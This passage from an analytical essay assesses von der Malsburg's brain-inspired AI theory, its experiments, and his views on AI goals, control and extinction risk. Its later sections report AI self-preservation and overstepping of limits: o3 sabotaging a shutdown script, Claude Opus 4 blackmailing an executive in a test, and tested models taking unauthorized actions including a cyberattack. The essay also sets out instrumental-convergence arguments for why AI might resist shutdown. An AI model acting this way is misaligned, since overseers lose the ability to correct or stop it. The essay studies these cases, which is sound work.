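| Gaps in a line | reliably filled up to 3 pixels | filled slightly better, with more errors elsewhere |

The result for new shapes is weak evidence of learning. Before training, the second stage copies the first, so an untrained network would also reproduce the house. The learned connections only make a difference when the image is damaged, so the noise tests are better evidence.

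The noise figures give the share of positions with at least one wrong signal. At the highest noise level, the experimenters flipped each of the four signals at a position with a probability of 20 percent, so 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, of positions contained an error. By the same formula, the autoencoder's 11.5 percent corresponds to about 3 percent of signals. The gap between the two networks is large by either measure.

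In most settings the network reversed about 95 percent of the flips. This rate is hard to interpret on its own because a line turns on only a small share of the 4,096 first-stage signals. Nearly all the flips therefore turn on a signal that should be off, and a network with no active signals would reverse almost all of them. Sager and colleagues also measured how much of the original activity survived and how much of the remaining activity was correct. They concede that these values may look low, but argue that anything above 21.2 percent is enough to tell lines apart, because the two most similar lines share only that percentage of their active neurons. By this standard, a line can remain recognizable while much of its representation is wrong.

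The autoencoder is also a weak baseline. It was trained only to copy clean lines, whereas engineers usually train denoising networks to turn noisy images into clean ones. The Cooperative Network Architecture was also trained only on clean lines, so the comparison does show that it handles noise absent from its training better than the autoencoder does. But the comparison doesn't support the paper's statement that the network is "competitive with state-of-the-art deep learning models".

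Filling gaps and removing noise require opposite threshold settings. A low threshold lets poorly supported neurons switch on, which closes gaps but lets more noise through. The network sometimes completed a line with six missing pixels. However, the experimenters chose the threshold, and the network had no mechanism for distinguishing parts of one line from separate strokes.

It is also unclear whether the network forms nets that cover whole objects. The paper shows the connections of a net for one diagonal line, but only the active neurons for the drawings. Training on single straight lines strengthens connections between pieces of the same line, so it isn't obvious what would connect the wall of the house to its roof. The drawing may activate several nets at once, one for each stroke. Sager and colleagues write that larger nets solve the binding problem "naturally", but they did not test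 whether the network can keep two touching objects apart.

Much of the network's success also comes from structure that its designers built in. They drew the filters by hand and used convolution, a standard technique that applies the same connections at every position, so a fragment learned in one place is available everywhere. Von der Malsburg proposes that a brain acquires such abilities by self-organization, but this experiment does not test that.

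The network has only one processing area, has not been tried on natural images and cannot recognize objects. Sager and colleagues say the next steps are to try natural images and to add areas linked by homeomorphic mappings. According to ZHAW, they hope the approach will use data and energy orders of magnitude more efficiently. The experiment gives no evidence for this. The experimenters chose to show the autoencoder more images, and they did not measure how few either network needed.

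Benjamin Grewe, a co-author, is similarly cautious about related work in his own group, telling Nickl (2026) in *How AI Can Learn Better* that the group's systems are "still in the early stages". The systems predict how several bodies move under gravity, and learn separate modules for gravity and for individual bodies. Grewe says this lets them handle changes that conventional networks often cannot, such as when someone removes a body or combines the forces differently.

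### Does AI only repeat human knowledge?

The prototypes are too small to show that von der Malsburg's approach can compete with deep learning, so his case still rests heavily on his claims about what deep learning cannot do. In Physik Journal he grants that current AI can absorb the human knowledge on the internet and reproduce it in perfect language, but says that this "intelligence" depends entirely on people. He adds that deep learning has no access to cooperative structures, whose self-consistency he calls the real source of creative intelligence.

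The article appeared in July 2026, two months after an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that May. The result is hard to describe as reproduction, because nobody had found a disproof that the model could have copied from its training text. In October, hpd opened its report on the Nuremberg symposium, where von der Malsburg spoke, by noting that an AI had solved hundreds of the most demanding mathematical problems.

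It is harder to judge how independently AI produced the best-known result of that autumn. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea, though the agents still had to turn it into a proof.

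Models can get beyond their examples partly because developers now also train them by rewarding correct answers, which a program checks automatically. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that practised on problems in this way and saw no worked solutions during this phase. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

Researchers dispute how much such training adds. Yue and colleagues reported later in 2025 that the original models, when allowed many attempts per problem, solved more problems than the versions trained with rewards. They argue that the rewards mostly make a model more likely to find answers it could already produce. This would favour von der Malsburg only if everything the original model could produce were a copy of something in its training text, and the Erdős result shows that a model can produce more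 than such copies.

His remark about self-consistency holds up less well. He compares the self-consistency of nets with mathematics, where a chain of reasoning must be free of contradictions. Deep learning systems now produce long proofs, whose parts have to agree with one another. A proof checker rejects the failed attempts, so he could attribute the agreement to the checker rather than the model, but the model still has to find a correct proof among far too many candidates to try at random.

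His claim about dependence still holds in a narrower form. The models learned mathematics from human writing before they practised on their own, and people built them and chose the famous problems. Mathematics also allows exact checks that ordinary life does not. A squirrel that misjudges a branch also gets immediate feedback, without anyone having to set up the task.

### Cars and robots

Von der Malsburg says driverless cars and humanoid robots make it painfully clear that AI cannot handle the natural environment without human help. He told hpd that even after decades and billions of kilometres, autonomous vehicles cannot cope with every situation.

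No human driver can cope with every situation either, so it is more informative to compare self-driving cars with people. Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for the robotaxi company Waymo, published such a comparison in 2025. By the end of that January, Waymo's cars had covered 56.7 million miles without a driver. They had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in this result, and its cars benefit from detailed maps and from staff who can send advice remotely when a car has trouble. But the cars drive in ordinary traffic, where the behaviour of pedestrians and other drivers is not scripted.

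Grewe makes a more limited criticism than von der Malsburg. He says that a self-driving vehicle may fail when familiar elements appear in a combination it has never seen, whereas someone who understands the underlying concepts can combine them. Such combinations are rare, so vehicles could have this weakness and still have a low average crash rate.

The criticism about data is better supported. A person learns to drive with tens of hours of practice, far less than any driverless car has had, but only after about seventeen years of seeing and moving through the world.

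Von der Malsburg's figure of billions of demonstrated movements is too high as a general requirement for humanoid robots, because a robot can learn to walk without demonstrations. In 2024, Radosavovic and colleagues reported using trial and error in simulation to train a transformer that controls a humanoid. They then transferred it to a real robot, which walked outdoors over several kinds of ground without further training.

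Household robots still relied on human examples in 2025, but on far fewer than billions. That April, the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model for wheeled robots with two arms. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. Its training included about 400 hours of household demonstrations with such robots in around 100 homes. At one movement per second, that would be 1.4 million movements. The developers also used data from other robots, as well as images and text from the web, so the total human material was much larger.

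So deep learning can act in the physical world, and it can learn some skills there without copying a human. Von der Malsburg is still right that it has needed far more preparation than an animal, especially for work with the hands. These results are from 2024 and 2025, so they give only a lower limit for what robots can do at the end of 2026.

### Inside a trained network

Von der Malsburg based his 2023 remark that trained matrices look like random noise on an essay about ChatGPT by Stephen Wolfram. Physicists can check this more exactly. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of connection strengths, which physicists can break down into a set of directions. Each direction has a singular value, a number that measures how strongly the layer amplifies input along it. If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers, the singular values fall within a range given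 by a formula called the Marchenko–Pastur law, so values outside that range are a sign of learning. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the range runs from half to one and a half times a scale set by the size of the entries.

Early results partly supported von der Malsburg. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) found that most singular values of trained networks' weight matrices follow the predictions for random matrices. Only the directions with the largest singular values seemed to contain learned information.

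The same three physicists then analysed the language models Bert, Pythia and an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024). Many of the models' matrices departed clearly from randomness, including those that attention uses to compare words. In some matrices, the departures occurred among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. One type of matrix, which processes the output of attention, stayed close to random.

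Staats and colleagues also compared the unusual directions with the directions along which the model's activity varies when it reads real text. In one layer of Bert, the overlap exceeded 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match expected by chance is a little over 0.1. Removing groups of directions from Bert and Pythia hurt performance most when the directions came from the non-random regions. One can therefore tell a trained matrix from noise, and find its important parts, using only the weights.

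This kind of analysis locates the learned structure but does not explain what it means. Other researchers have made some progress in interpreting it by training a second network to break a model's activity into features that people can understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model identified the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and then promoted the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the Texas features had helped produce the original answer.

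This is close to the kind of reading that von der Malsburg hopes nets will allow, but it is far from a full explanation of a model. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there the second network captures only part of the computation. Von der Malsburg was wrong that the matrices look like noise, but people still cannot read most of what a large model has learned.

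## Goals, human control and the risk of extinction

A machine built on von der Malsburg's principles would start with a few very simple goals. He told hpd that it would then have to mature by itself, through playful practice in direct physical contact with its surroundings and through examples set by people. He expects this upbringing to automatically make it part of human society.

### How innate goals guide learning

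Von der Malsburg takes his idea of an innate goal from Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who studied inborn behaviour in animals. In the 2022 paper, von der Malsburg and colleagues write that genes lay down each drive, such as hunger or avoiding danger, as a behavioural schema. A trigger in the environment activates the schema, the animal responds and evaluates the result, and the experience modifies the schema. In Tinbergen's herring gulls, for example, a red spot on the parent's bill triggers the chick's pecking, and the chick gets food.

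A few suitably connected neurons may be enough for such a schema. Connecting it with a complicated scene is the hard part, and the paper calls this the basic goal of learning. In the paper's example, a lioness stalking prey has to combine many factors into one strategy, and a single small disturbance can make her fail.

The paper does not describe the whole hunt, but its mechanism would work roughly like this. Hunger activates a hunting schema with roles for prey, cover and a route. Homeomorphic mapping, the one-to-one matching of nets, links these roles to a particular zebra, a patch of tall grass and the ground between them. The lioness attends to these things and ignores most of the rest. If the zebra bolts, she has to work out which of many details was responsible, a problem called credit assignment. Because the mapping has already identified the relevant elements, she can learn from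 the failure by strengthening or creating a few connections, whereas back-propagation adjusts every connection in the network.

This shortcut can discard important details. Suppose the zebra bolted because the wind turned and carried the lioness's scent to it. If her schema has no role for wind, the mapping treats wind as irrelevant, and she loses the detail she most needed. She must also store the lesson at the right level of abstraction. "Approach against the wind" will help her next time, but "avoid this patch of grass" probably won't. Von der Malsburg and colleagues say that an animal must learn how to find this level, but they do not explain how it does so.

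The lioness can learn this way only because she already understands what she sees. The paper therefore divides learning into two stages. The brain first acquires its basic toolkit for modelling its surroundings, then relates what it perceives to its schemata in ever finer detail. Developmental robotics, which builds robots to learn as infants do, works on the first stage.

Human children also acquire new goals from other people. According to the paper, they do so through innate wishes to please and imitate others. A child who copies a parent sweeping the floor, for example, may come to care whether the floor is clean. The paper attributes humans' intellectual superiority over animals to the many schemata they take from their culture.

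A machine would need similar gateways, because living among people is not enough. A pet tortoise can live with a family for fifty years without adopting its customs. Von der Malsburg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has reproduced the human process artificially, so his remark that a machine would join society "automatically" understates the work required.

### Given goals, free means

Von der Malsburg criticizes current AI for lacking goals and autonomy, yet he told hpd that people should not allow AI to set its own goals as long as they are in control. These positions are compatible because he does not think an autonomous being has to choose its goals, and animals don't choose theirs. According to the 2022 paper, true autonomy requires a complete set of abstract goals and the ability to relate them to concrete situations. For example, a robot whose goal is to keep a kitchen safe could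 decide to mop up spilled oil even if nobody had ever mentioned oil to it.

Von der Malsburg wants people to set narrow limits on what AI does, using the same mechanism that applies abstract goals to situations. An abstract prohibition would apply to a situation by matching its parts to the parts of the scene.

Goals acquired through social gateways make a robot harder to control. A robot designed to please people may pick up goals that its designers never approved, including goals from people who mean harm. Designers could block such learning, but they would give up what the 2022 paper describes as the source of human superiority. If they allow it, safety depends on the robot's innate limits and on how reliably it recognizes when those limits apply.

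That recognition can fail. A surgeon and an attacker both cut a person with a knife, so a prohibition defined by those elements and their arrangement would fit both cases. To tell them apart, the robot must also represent consent and purpose, which have no visible shape, unlike the faces that von der Malsburg's models have matched.

He also told hpd that it is completely unnecessary to give AI a will to survive, a claim to power or an equivalent of human dignity. He compared AI to dogs and horses, whose drives confine them to their roles and who are quite content if people keep them in a way that suits their nature. He said people should structure and train "our artificial servants" in the same way.

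Dogs and horses do have a will to survive, however, and a frightened horse may bolt with its rider. People can manage these animals because humans are more intelligent and have bred them for thousands of years, but neither advantage would carry over to AGI. A useful robot would also need some drives that resemble self-preservation, since it has to recharge its battery and avoid falling down the stairs. Von der Malsburg could allow these drives and still leave out any drive to resist the robot's owner, but designers would have to keep the two separate.

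His view of dignity also raises the moral question of what people would owe a machine that is content to serve them. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2020 that if an AI had the moral status of a human, it would be wrong to design it to be happily servile. Von der Malsburg's condition that people treat animals according to their nature suggests that even a contented servant is owed something. The question is especially pressing for him because he wrote in Physik Journal that the collective dynamics of cooperative nets constitute mental phenomena, so by his own theory a machine with such nets might have a mind.

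### Self-preservation as a means

A machine may have reasons to protect itself even if its designers leave out a survival drive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It cannot play when it is off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the owner permanently, and a goal that concerns only chess gives it no reason to avoid murder.

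The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalizes this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. He argues that even agents that place no final value on their own survival would often value it as a means. They would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing their goals, since they are more likely to achieve their present goals if they keep them. For software that can copy itself, preserving its goals may matter more than preserving any particular machine. Such resistance to change would be a serious problem for von der Malsburg's plan, because people could not easily correct a badly chosen innate goal.

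Bostrom's thesis is open to dispute. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what rational agents would choose if their desires were selected at random. He found a bias towards preserving their desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, but no general bias towards self-preservation, because such an agent may prefer a future in which it is switched off. However, engineers choose goals deliberately. They want machines that finish jobs, and most jobs require the machine to keep running.

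Von der Malsburg's schemata suggest another reply. Omohundro's robot has a drive to play chess that never fades, but many animal drives fade once satisfied. A lioness, for example, stops hunting after she has eaten. A machine with such drives would have less reason to resist being switched off after it finished a task. This helps less with tasks that never end, such as looking after an elderly person. It also conflicts somewhat with von der Malsburg's definition of intelligence as the successful pursuit of goals in changing circumstances, since an owner's attempt to switch the machine off is one such change.

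Experiments show that current models sometimes do what Omohundro predicted. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, gave language models mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The drop suggests that o3 was mostly trying to finish its task, which can lead a model to protect itself even without a survival drive.

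A month later, Anthropic published an experiment in which models managed a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so this figure does not measure how often they would do this in ordinary use.

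AI models have since acted harmfully outside simulations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing took unauthorized actions, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incidents occurred during tests of hacking ability, so the models may have been pursuing an assigned task too far rather than trying to preserve themselves. Von der Malsburg's narrow limits would still have to prevent this kind of failure.

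Von der Malsburg could reply that these models learned from human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots who fight for their lives. He has likened the models' learning algorithms to copying devices. A machine that matured through play would have less such writing to copy, so it might be less likely to resort to blackmail. But this reply does not address Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot protects itself without having learned from human writing.

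### Who designs the drives?

In *Two subsystems*, part of his series on the safety of brain-like AGI, Steven Byrnes (2026) describes the brain in a similar way to von der Malsburg but reaches a much more worrying conclusion. He assigns over 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, to a "Learning Subsystem" whose output is initially useless, and the brainstem and hypothalamus to a "Steering Subsystem", which contains the innate drives and sends reward signals to the rest of the brain. Similar learning algorithms can produce very different behaviour because a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward high social status. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes traces all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, to innate drives.

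Byrnes thinks developers will have to include some drives, such as curiosity, because a young system would not learn without them. They could leave out the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness and still get a highly intelligent machine. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of these instincts but understand the world well. Developers could also add drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He therefore expects brain-like AGI to have dangerous, non-human motives unless researchers work out how social instincts operate and persuade developers to build them in.

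Von der Malsburg's artificial servant would presumably need a drive to do what its owner wants. Byrnes considers such a drive conceivable, but says nobody knows how to implement it. One difficulty is that innate circuits have no direct access to learned concepts. For example, an inborn circuit makes mice flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. This circuit cannot rely on the visual cortex, because the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent birds. The owner's wishes are a far more abstract concept than an approaching bird.

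Homeomorphic mapping might solve this problem. An innate schema could find its learned counterpart by matching the types and arrangement of their parts, so designers would not need to know which neurons to connect. But someone would still have to specify what the parts of an owner's wish are and how a robot could recognize them before it understands people.

Copying human social instincts would not guarantee safety either. Von der Malsburg seems aware of their dangers, since his publication list at FIAS includes a 2019 chapter titled "The human group instinct as basis of culture and atrocities". Byrnes's forecast depends on guesses about what developers will do, and von der Malsburg would presumably agree that they should choose drives carefully. But he talks as if they already knew how to build the drives they choose. Byrnes is more convincing here, because nobody has yet shown how to build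 a drive that reliably refers to what people want.

### The argument against extinction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Von der Malsburg told hpd that the resulting debate astonished him. He summarized Coxon as claiming that AI had already reached AGI and that there was a real chance it could exterminate humanity within a decade. Von der Malsburg thinks these claims are logically incompatible, because a fully intelligent AI would see that its existence depends on a functioning world economy run by people. He argues that such an AI would certainly not destroy humanity on purpose and would probably be clever enough not to do so by accident.

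The summary does not match Coxon's posts as NDTV quotes them. Coxon wrote that AI systems would "soon" be superhuman, and that the people building them believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he puts the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He considers the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which could emerge once AI systems improve themselves. Such future systems may depend on people less than current ones do.

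The two claims are compatible even in von der Malsburg's version, because he says only that an intelligent AI would *probably* avoid destroying humanity by accident, which leaves some chance that it would not. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 percent.

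The argument is also hard to reconcile with his view that designers need not give an AI any will to survive. An AI would spare people for the sake of its own existence only if it cared about continuing to exist. If it doesn't care, its dependence on people may give it no reason to protect them. If it cares because it needs to exist to achieve its goals, then Omohundro is right, and leaving out a survival drive will not make it a docile servant.

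Von der Malsburg's best option is to accept that an AI would value its existence as a means to its goals, and to argue that this would make it cautious. An AI that needs power stations, chip factories and repair crews has a strong reason to keep the economy running. This is a good argument against deliberate extermination in the near future, at least by an AI with long-term goals. It is a weaker argument against a loss of control, because an AI could need human workers without needing them to be in charge. According to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026), Coxon told New York's city council in October that he thinks such a loss of control is likely and could end in extinction.

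Machines may also stop depending on people once they can run mines, factories and power stations by themselves. Von der Malsburg has a reason to think this is far off, since he believes deep learning handles the physical world badly. But he wants to replace deep learning with machines that handle the physical world well, and if he succeeded, his argument would apply for a shorter time.

He illustrates the danger with horses. American farms and towns once depended on them, and the country had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work, about 3 million were left.
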